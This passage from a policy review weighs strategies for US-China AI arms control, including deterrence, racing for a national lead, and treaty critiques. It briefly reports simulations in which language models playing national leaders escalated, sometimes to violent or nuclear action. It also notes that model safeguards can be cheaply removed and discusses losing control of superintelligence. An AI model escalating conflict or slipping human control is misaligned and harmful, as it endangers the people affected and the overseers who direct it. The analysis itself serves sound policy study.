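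Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how long the unstable period will last. Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On Kreps's timetable, the "temporary" instability could last longer than the period from 1945 to 1962. It could end soon if Brundage is right, but governments would then have little time to build the openness Kreps's plan requires.

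The arrival of AGI may also not end the ambiguity. AGI has no agreed definition, which Kreps herself says is part of the problem. Once governments agreed that it existed, they could start worrying about who was closest to superintelligence. Better forecasts might not prevent war either, since a government might attack because it correctly foresaw that its rival would soon be much stronger.

The nuclear comparison supports Kreps's view that uncertainty was dangerous, but the improvement after 1962 took more than time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, and they built forces more likely to survive an attack. Several later nuclear alerts showed that the danger remained.

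### Evidence that could settle the matter

Intelligence agencies could test how visible AI progress is by predicting how well a rival's next model will perform and checking the prediction when the model is released. Repeated surprises would count against MAIM, while accurate predictions would support it, though less so if the rival kept its best systems secret. Developers could also measure how much research speeds up as AI does more of it. If progress stayed steady enough for a rival to catch up or respond within months, there would be less pressure to attack early.

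Submarines are harder to judge from outside, because a navy that learned to track them would keep the discovery secret. A country can partly test how well its own submarines hide by using its best AI to hunt for them. A few successful hunts would be a reason to invest in countermeasures before a crisis, though they would not show that an enemy could destroy the entire fleet at once.

The answers matter in combination:

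| | Nuclear forces stay hidden | AI can find nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can see AI progress** | Little reason to attack, and time to respond | Strong reason to attack, and a fair chance of hitting the right project in time |
| **Rivals cannot see AI progress** | False alarms are likely, but a government can better afford to wait | Strong reason to attack on poor evidence |

Fearon expects nuclear forces to stay hidden, and Kreps wants to make AI progress easier to see. MAIM is most useful when AI threatens nuclear forces but rivals can still see each other's AI progress. Deterrence is least reliable when neither side can see the other's AI progress and both fear for their nuclear forces. A government would then have to choose between striking on a guess and trusting a rival it could not observe.

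## The case for gaining a national lead before negotiating

A government far enough ahead in AI has less need to attack a rival's project or to trust the rival, because the rival could not overtake it soon. Advocates of a national lead would use the spare time for safety. If making a new system safe took nine months of extra work, a country with a two-year lead could do it and still be 15 months ahead, but a country with a six-month lead would fall behind. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader also takes more precautions the further ahead it is, if every team can see the others' capabilities.

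The lead would also keep a hostile government from dominating everybody else, and it would let the leading country bargain by offering to slow down or to share what it had built.

### Aschenbrenner and Amodei in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the best-known version of this argument in June 2024, shortly after losing his job on an OpenAI safety team. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence would give a military advantage comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that authoritarian governments could use it for conquest abroad and total control at home. He thought the greatest danger was a tight race in which each side abandoned caution for fear of the other. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" some months of it for extra alignment work. He argued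 that the country could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Aschenbrenner did not expect private companies to manage this. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* recounts that he forecast the US government would absorb the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028, and that he wanted nuclear deterrence against strikes on American data centres.

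Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed a coalition of democracies that would restrict its rivals' access to chips and use AI for "robust military superiority". The coalition would share the benefits of AI with other countries in return for their support. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that such language gives China and Russia good reason to fear for their security.

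### The strategy in 2026

Amodei's company, Anthropic, now wants both a slowdown and a bigger lead. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic argued Chinese developers had stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and by distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, an inexpensive way to copy its abilities. Four months later Amodei called for slower improvement in AI. The two requests are compatible, because a company far ahead of foreign competitors can slow down at less risk. But Chinese officials cannot easily tell whether Americans want the lead for safety or want to keep it permanently.

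The US government has shown more interest in gaining a lead than in negotiating. An executive order of January 2025, quoted in GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, commits the country to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States might pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too (AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). Rendall and colleagues doubt that this administration would use a lead as Aschenbrenner intended, since it has shown little concern about alignment.

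The United States has also let China buy chips that could help it catch up. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese firms buy Nvidia's H200 chips, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government (FDD, 2025). A House committee later said the government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, compared such exports to selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race (Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026)).

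Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Joe Biden, wants to reverse these sales and use the resulting lead to get a deal. He made this argument in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published on 24 September 2026, while Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. McGuire thinks a deal is extremely unlikely now because China still believes it can overtake the United States. In his reading of arms control history, a trailing state accepts limits only once it has given up on winning. His main precedent is the INF Treaty of 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 under the treaty, after Mikhail Gorbachev concluded that his country could not afford to keep competing.

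In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026, McGuire argued that the United States should first use "maximum pressure" to convince China that it cannot catch up. Washington would stop Chinese companies from buying American chips, renting them through the cloud, smuggling them, or making their own with American tools. He estimated that this could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He expected Chinese leaders to then prefer an early deal to a worse one later, and to keep to it for fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect cheating. He rejected two alternatives: letting China catch up and trusting its good faith, or waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis.

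Goldstein and Salib (2026) start from the same American advantage but expect China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place (*How to Make an AI Deal With China*). They would use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. In AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, Miles Brundage and Grace Werner favour competing and negotiating at the same time, since they expect China to develop advanced AI whatever Washington does. RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy also seeks an American advantage while developing the technology to verify a possible agreement (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). Dodge and Hochberg (2026) would not negotiate limits even from a strong position (*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*).

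### Where the figures come from

Estimates of the American lead mostly agree. McGuire put it at eight months in the spring and at six months to a year in September. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, gave an average of six to nine months across models, and said it would have been 12 to 18 months without distillation (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants Washington to restrict. Chan told a House committee in April that the lead was "several months or more". All three compare existing models, so it is not possible to tell from their estimates who would reach superintelligence first.

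The chip figures vary more, partly because they compare different things:

| Estimate | Chinese output of AI computing power in 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high assumptions | 4% | Huawei with Nvidia |
| McGuire, median assumptions | Under 3% | Huawei with Nvidia |
| McGuire, before the May summit | About 2% | China with US firms |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | 1–2% | Huawei with the United States |

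For the first two rows, McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, multiplied each chip's performance by the number he expected its maker to produce. His median case had Huawei making a million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia making 6.75 million that were more powerful. His high case doubled Huawei's output. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) puts China's share at around 4%, which matches McGuire's high case. Feith (2026) gave the lowest estimate in Senate testimony. Measured in equivalents of one advanced Nvidia chip, it compares 62,000 to 160,000 Huawei chips with 6.89 million American ones.

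It may seem odd that a country making 2% as much computing power is only eight months behind. A rough calculation helps to explain it. According to McGuire, the compute used in frontier training has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Better methods have also cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year, so the frontier moves by a factor of about 12.6 a year. If Chinese developers had a share *s* of American compute, knew the same methods and grew at the same pace, their lag in years would be

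log(1/*s*) / log(12.6)

With *s* at 2%, the lag is about 18 months, compared with 15 months at 4% and 22 months at 1%. An eight-month lag corresponds to a share of about 18%, far more than China makes.

McGuire's forecast of 18 to 24 months is therefore plausible if Chinese companies have to rely on their own chips, but at present they don't. Mahmood writes that most of China's computing power comes from smuggled American chips and from chips that Chinese users access remotely. Distillation narrows the gap further, and hardware controls would not stop it. Chhabra said Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that were involved in distillation, which suggests that distillation is hard to contain.

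Controls might also speed up the industry they are meant to hold back. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, points out that Huawei moved production of its Ascend chips from Taiwan to mainland China after American restrictions, and had a slightly better version by 2022. McGuire replies that Huawei's progress has since stalled. Huawei's published plans show new chips for 2026 that are less powerful than its best chip of 2025, while Nvidia's advantage in chip performance grows from fivefold to seventeenfold by late 2027. McGuire has the better evidence for the next year or two, but ITIF's warning matters more if the competition lasts into the 2030s.

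### The time it takes to build a lead

Even if Chinese progress stopped, the American lead could grow by only one month per month. Extending it from eight months to 24 would take at least 16 months, or 32 if the controls halved the speed of Chinese progress. A campaign that began in December 2026 would reach its goal in April 2028 in the first case and in August 2029 in the second, and negotiations would still have to follow.

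Waiting for a national lead before negotiating may leave it too late. In the interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. But both thought the United States should stop antagonising China if it was going to need a treaty.

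The United States would also struggle to use its lead both for safety work and as leverage over China. If it spent a year of the lead on safety, China would be a year closer and might start to believe again that it could win. Keeping the whole lead as leverage would leave the United States no extra time for safety until China signed a treaty.

A lead is also little use if others can steal it. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute who recently joined OpenAI's board, wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

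### The Manhattan trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against racing by starting from the assumptions used to justify it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this, then examine what else would follow from those assumptions.

An American project that could cancel China's nuclear deterrent would threaten China's survival and so make war more likely. Chinese leaders might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of such an attack. China might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, but rivals can watch its energy use, construction and researchers.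 Or China might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

The last of these is a problem for McGuire, who wants Chinese leaders to stop believing they can catch up. Katzke and Futerman's reasoning implies that this belief is one of the few things that would keep China from attacking.

Losing control also becomes more dangerous. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could defeat those of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would probably be decisive only if its abilities improved very suddenly, before other states could respond. Its developers would then have very little time to learn how to control it. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so winning the race could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

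They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, it should hold back too when

10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* > 1/9

With these numbers, an 11% chance that the rival will show restraint is enough to justify cooperating. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the chance would have to be 50%. The argument for cooperation is therefore much stronger for governments that share Katzke and Futerman's view of the dangers.

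A rational government could end up racing. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, and it considers those outcomes equally bad. It should go ahead, but if inspections reduced the chance of China building it to 5%, it should stop.

### If the advantage is large but not decisive

Much of the trap depends on whether an AI lead would be decisive. If James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, China has less reason to start a war over an American lead. The argument about losing control also weakens, because the AI might not be able to overpower an army and its abilities might improve slowly enough for safety work to keep pace. The domestic danger changes least, because the nuclear weapons that can protect China from an American government with powerful AI do not protect Americans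 from that government.

Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. They think a leader is unlikely to pull away gradually until its advantage becomes decisive, because rivals would see this coming and interfere, and because the benefits of gradual progress would spread across borders.

Their reply is therefore stronger against Aschenbrenner, who expected dominance, than against someone who wants a modest lead in ordinary AI. McGuire falls somewhere between the two. His plan requires Chinese leaders to see American AI as a "profound risk" to their security, because otherwise they could accept second place and carry on without a deal. But if they are too frightened, sabotage may look better than signing. A wider lead makes carrying on less attractive, but it also tempts Washington to demand harsher terms, which makes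 a deal less attractive too. The plan has the best chance if the United States demands less of China than its lead would allow, which is closer to what Goldstein and Salib propose.

Chinese officials also would not know whether an American lead would stay modest. They would have to judge from the outside, and several American companies say openly that they hope to build superintelligence.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

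In his 2026 chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examines the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which they compare with past groups that had inside information and an interest in exaggerating foreign threats. They also note that the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race is missing.

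McGuire, by contrast, says that both governments regard leadership in AI as a matter of survival, and cites Chinese chip smuggling and distillation as evidence. The disagreement is partly about the goal of the race. A government with no interest in superintelligence would still smuggle chips if it wanted better factories, weapons and exports.

The only official US-China talks on AI under Biden, held in Geneva in 2024, are similarly ambiguous. American technical experts came to discuss extreme risks, while Chinese diplomats complained about export controls. McGuire takes this as proof that China sees safety talks as a way to catch up. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in May that the two sides had expected different conversations.

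Spending is firmer evidence. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. That doesn't look like an all-out Chinese effort, although McGuire blames Chinese cloud companies' low spending on the shortage of chips to buy. A second Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis, from July, also calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world. A government that put winning the race above everything else would be unlikely to burden its companies this way, but it could exempt a secret state project from the rules.

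Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. A year later, Mahmood reported that China's top spy chief had warned that AI seriously threatens the Communist Party's rule. A party that feared losing power to AI would have a motive to accept limits on it, but also to make sure that no foreign government developed superintelligence first.

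### What would count as evidence

The American nuclear monopoly is the one historical example of a long national lead, and during it the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan and built its own bomb. McGuire would say that Stalin may have expected to catch up, but if so, even a two-year lead in AI might not be enough to discourage Xi.

There is little evidence that those ahead in AI use their lead to work on safety, and the shrinking time for outside tests that Brundage noted suggests they do not. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 is not an example, because it did not stop development. A clear example would be a leading developer stopping a major training project for several months to answer a specific safety question while a competitor was catching up. Governments could make a promise to use a lead for safety more believable by announcing beforehand which test results would trigger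 a pause and how much of the lead they would give up.

McGuire's forecast is easier to check. If tighter controls halved the speed of Chinese progress, the gap would grow from eight months to about 14 months within a year. If the forecast is right, Chinese negotiators would also offer more as the gap grew. If they offered less, or if China gathered its best chips and researchers into a secret national project, the pressure would be creating the race that Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Americans have imagined.

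## The case that AI is too unlike nuclear technology for this model

Treaty supporters borrow from the NPT, supporters of MAIM from mutual assured destruction, and Chris McGuire from the INF Treaty. A fourth group thinks any nuclear precedent is a poor guide to AI. Some of these critics would welcome international agreements on how states use AI, but not limits on who may build it. Others would focus on domestic rules and stronger defences.

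Their objections don't all count equally against a treaty. A difference between AI and nuclear technology weakens the case for any treaty if negotiators couldn't design institutions to handle it. Otherwise, it weakens only the case for copying the IAEA or the NPT.

### A technology with civilian uses everywhere

Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), and a country without reactors can generate electricity in other ways. AI is a general-purpose technology that almost any industry might use. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), Afina and Lewis call AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons" in the sense that companies increasingly design it for mass use.

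Peaceful AI is also hard to separate from dangerous AI. A country can run a light-water reactor on imported fuel without enriching uranium to weapons grade or extracting plutonium. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that AI has no comparable peaceful "mode", because a model that helps chemists find new medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The nuclear line is less clear than they suggest, since a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. But inspectors can measure the enrichment level, and nobody has a similar measure of a model's purpose.

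Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions that affect how easily states can cooperate:

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Motives for development | Mainly military | Mainly military | Military and economic |
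| Separating civilian from military use | Partly possible | Partly possible | Impossible |
| Verification | Inspectors visit chemical plants; no system for biology | Inspectors can observe materials | Software is hard to observe; large-scale computing is partly observable |
| Effect on reputation | Strong taboo | Stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
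| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying |
| Time available | Decades before a full treaty | Decades before a full treaty | Possibly shorter |

Dasdan thinks the most important barrier is that states can't separate economic AI from military AI. The same models, training methods and chips serve both purposes, so a state that restricted military AI would also have to restrict the AI its economy uses, and would lose productivity. Companies' competition for customers and governments' competition for military advantage also reinforce each other, and either would continue if the other eased.

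The ratings are Dasdan's own qualitative judgements, and the table makes AI look somewhat worse than it should. The first three rows overlap, since AI's economic importance counts against it in each. The entry for substitutes is also doubtful. AI as a whole may have no substitute, but a slightly older model can often replace the newest one. AI Frontiers says open models just behind the frontier may be good enough for most business and core military uses, which is one reason it gives for why chip controls might achieve little. It also suggests that countries could give up the frontier without losing much.

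AI's civilian value weakens the case for any treaty that limits its development, because people would forgo benefits. In the earlier comparison of *p* × *L* with (1 − *p*) × *G*, those benefits are part of *G*, the gain from racing if nothing goes wrong. How much they would lose depends on where the limit is set and how long it lasts. The MIRI draft could deny people better models for decades, including useful ones, because nobody can identify dangerous training runs by their purpose.

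### Software that anyone can copy

Afina and Lewis point out that nuclear materials give off distinctive signatures and that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of the materials. A trained AI model is a file of numbers and has no such physical signature. IAEA bookkeeping works because a plant that secretly ships out a kilogram of plutonium has a kilogram less than its records show. If somebody copies a model, the original stays in place, so an inspector finds nothing missing. Once a developer has published a model, very little can stop it from spreading, and Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with some further training.

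The critics disagree about whether AI has an equivalent of uranium. Klyman and Piliero think advanced chips come close, and wrote in 2024 that the United States and China had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no "excludable" input, one that its owners can keep from everyone else. One Taiwanese company dominates the production of advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, but smugglers already evade export controls and Chinese firms may eventually catch up. On this view, the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something outsiders can't get elsewhere.

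Even if inspectors can monitor the chips, an agency that tried to track finished models as the IAEA tracks uranium would probably fail, because models can be copied. A treaty can avoid this problem by stopping developers from training dangerous models, but it would have to be stricter about cheating than the NPT. One leaked model could give everyone the same capability, whereas North Korea's bomb did not give every other country a bomb.

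### Companies, speed and disagreement about risk

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but companies lead AI development. In 2023, firms produced 51 notable machine learning models and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's worry that private companies might undervalue national interests. Kissinger and Allison also noted that AI could change substantially during negotiations.

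Careful treaty design can mostly address the problem of private ownership. Inspectors already visit privately owned plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. A government can control a large AI company, as the US order against Anthropic showed, but controlling thousands of small developers would be much harder.

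Negotiators can partly solve the problem of speed too. Fixed numerical limits would become outdated, but a treaty might avoid this if its limits can be revised. Afina and Lewis recommend the International Telecommunication Union as a model because its members regularly revise the rules for radio at a world conference. The MIRI draft similarly lets a technical body propose new limits.

A less familiar objection, made in AI Frontiers, is that no obvious line separates countries that have AI from those that don't, so a nonproliferation treaty would lack a natural limit. A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat it. Better AI makes a country stronger by degrees, as better aircraft carriers or engines do. The article allows that superintelligence could be an exception, because it might give its creator a lasting advantage,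 but calls the concept "ambiguous and unproven". Treaty supporters base most of their case on this exception. The objection is therefore strong against a treaty on ordinary AI but not against one on superintelligence, although negotiators would still have to choose a measurable limit somewhere below superintelligence.

The critics also doubted that AI posed an existential danger. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, wrote that nobody had yet established a credible way for AI to destroy the world. He concluded from nuclear history that states have to agree that a threat is real and what it is before they will act together. Later that year, Afina and Lewis found "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had left no doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

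Both articles are more than three years old, so they are weak evidence about the danger now. Stewart's claim about consensus holds up better, because governments that see no threat are unlikely to accept burdensome limits, even if they are mistaken. The disagreement will be an obstacle to any serious treaty for as long as it lasts. But agreement about danger doesn't produce treaties quickly either, since the NPT opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. Dasdan notes that governments could learn from the use of chemical and nuclear weapons before they completed the treaties, but they would have to act before anyone deployed a sufficiently dangerous AI.

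### Buying time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI may soon help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons. She doubts that governments can contain such AI for long. Each year's best model costs more to train than the last, but matching any given level of performance gets cheaper over time.

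Policies can therefore have two kinds of target. A frontier target is the most advanced systems at any given time, which only a few developers can afford to build. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making smallpox, and more people can afford it over time. Toner asks readers to imagine that bombs needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with large enrichment plants but end up watching everyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

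Suppose that reproducing a dangerous model costs $100 million, and that the cost falls threefold a year, the rate at which better methods have been cutting the necessary compute. A group with $1 million could afford it after a little over four years. The group would probably wait for a richer developer to publish a similar model instead. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. Keeping powerful models private could extend that gap to years, but only if every developer with enough money did so, including those abroad.

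Toner calls the gap an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They could help power companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, or develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She would lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of frontier models and testing them for signs of what is coming. Anthropic created such a delay in April 2026, when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws, as Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*.

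*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling what developers build and share becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also gets in the way of beneficial uses. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) recommends defensive AI that learns what normal activity looks like and responds to anything unusual, from phishing emails to malicious DNA designs.

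Kapoor and Narayanan oppose controls more strongly than Toner does. They expect that a government determined to stop the spread of AI would have to license models, restrict open releases and perhaps limit where researchers could travel. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still make these controls ineffective. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, and give the example of automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no human can match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies and organisations to work together, whereas a president can restrict a company by order.

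The software example doesn't apply easily to biology. A company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes much longer.

Toner also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is "much less sanguine" that societies could adapt to machines more capable than humans, and thinks controls on the largest computing clusters are more realistic than controls on small ones. She sees promise in using features built into chips to verify agreements between the United States and China. Her argument therefore gives little support to opponents of a treaty on superintelligence.

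However, it does raise a problem for a treaty meant to last decades. Superintelligence may need a frontier computing cluster at first, but preventing everyone from ever building it means blocking the same level of capability however little compute it comes to require. If the necessary compute fell threefold a year, it would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. The MIRI draft restricts research on better training methods for this reason. If those restrictions failed, the treaty would also only buy time, and its value would depend on whether researchers used that time to make AI safe.

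### What the critics would do instead

For products that companies sell, Afina and Lewis suggest oversight like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments. They would add an international body to assess the evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate change. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Congress to require transparency about the risks of automating AI research, along with incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year.

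Fist and Khan explain the institute's reasoning in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a reply to AI company employees who had called on governments to "pace" development. They find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much it will accelerate AI or create severe risks. They think some preparation is worthwhile despite this uncertainty.

A government can adopt such rules without asking its rivals. The rules would also produce some of the evidence that Stewart thinks states need before they will cooperate. But they would not bind developers abroad, and a regulator that tests products before sale could miss a system that became dangerous inside the company. Kapoor and Narayanan would object that the rules go too far, because a requirement to get approval for each new model is one of the interventions they fear.

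Klyman and Piliero would limit how countries behave rather than what capabilities they have. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property, although both countries kept the means to do so. The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement restricted dangerous manoeuvres but not ships, so it did not become outdated when navies got better ships. The Outer Space Treaty bans countries from stationing nuclear weapons in orbit but lets them build rockets. Klyman and Piliero propose a similar US-China promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations, and suggest that states could notify each other of large training runs.

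Several of these models are binding agreements, so the people who recommend them object more to limits on capability than to treaties. Their approach suits tools that governments control, but a government's promise about how it would use superintelligence would be worth little if that government could not control the system.

### Narrow agreements on military AI

Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, would apply compute limits to military AI but not to civilian research. They suspect that compute predicts danger more reliably in military systems than in general ones, and propose experiments to test this. Because it may be too early for formal limits, they see a role for confidence-building measures, such as openness about military AI research.

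They admit that verification is not ready. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors used neutron measurements to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a military AI would escalate a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which five language models played national decision-makers. All five escalated to some degree, and most took violent or nuclear action in a few runs.

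Dasdan's main objection applies especially to this plan. A state could train a powerful model in a civilian data centre and then give it to the army. A limit on all large training runs would close that loophole, but it would also restrict civilian AI development, which Fujimoto and Benz want to avoid.

In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Shaw, Herzog and Potter focus on AI that affects nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They argue that leading AI companies can change global security faster than states can write rules, and that releasing a model may directly affect the danger from such weapons. They therefore want governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology together before early choices become hard to reverse. Bringing companies into arms control answers the objection about private ownership, but it gives them a say in the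 rules that would restrain them.

Narrow agreements have not been easy to reach either. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds broad agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but states have not clearly defined which actions this covers. In Geneva in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

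The supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons is not necessarily easier to negotiate than one on superintelligence, because armies already want autonomous weapons, while no state yet has superintelligence and some leaders might come to fear it.

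### What the nuclear comparison is still useful for

Hatz tested how useful the comparison is by looking at how researchers use it. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works, screened their titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up their references. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing law to particular uses of AI.

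The 43 works address four problem areas:

- how societies first try to control a transformative technology
- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- safety regulation within countries

Hatz's central finding is that many of these works do not depend on a close similarity between AI and nuclear technology. Some borrow concepts, as MAIM does from nuclear deterrence. Others use nuclear history to identify mistakes to avoid. Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and warned against postponing AI safety work in the hope that secrecy would keep rivals far behind. The comparison can also make ambitious ideas respectable, since governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. Differences can be useful too, because working out why an IAEA for AI would fail may show what a better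 institution needs.

Her selection rules favour this conclusion, because researchers who thought nuclear history irrelevant to AI would have had little reason to write a work that qualified. The review is good evidence of how people use the comparison, but not of whether their recommendations would work.

Some arguments for a treaty depend more than others on AI resembling nuclear technology. Rival states have accepted intrusive inspections before, which is enough to show that an AI treaty is conceivable. Expecting countries to accept inspection in return for access to chips, as many did in return for nuclear technology, requires a much closer resemblance, because the offer loses its value if those countries can get good enough AI without accepting it.

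## How strong is the evidence that AI could cause a global catastrophe?

A treaty that held back frontier AI for decades would deprive people of a great deal, so its supporters need evidence of a comparably large danger. They fear that people will misuse AI, that humans will lose control of it, or that it will cause a war between states. Researchers have already seen misuse and failures of control on a small scale. Nobody has seen AI cause a war, although a nuclear war would undoubtedly do enormous damage.

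### Misuse by people

Most of the direct evidence of misuse comes from cybercrime. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combine software that companies use to test their own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

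That judgement describes what attackers had done by 24 November, which may be less than the best models can do. A week later, the NCSC warned of a big jump in AI's hacking ability in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built, which contained no planted flaws, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC's head expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026)).

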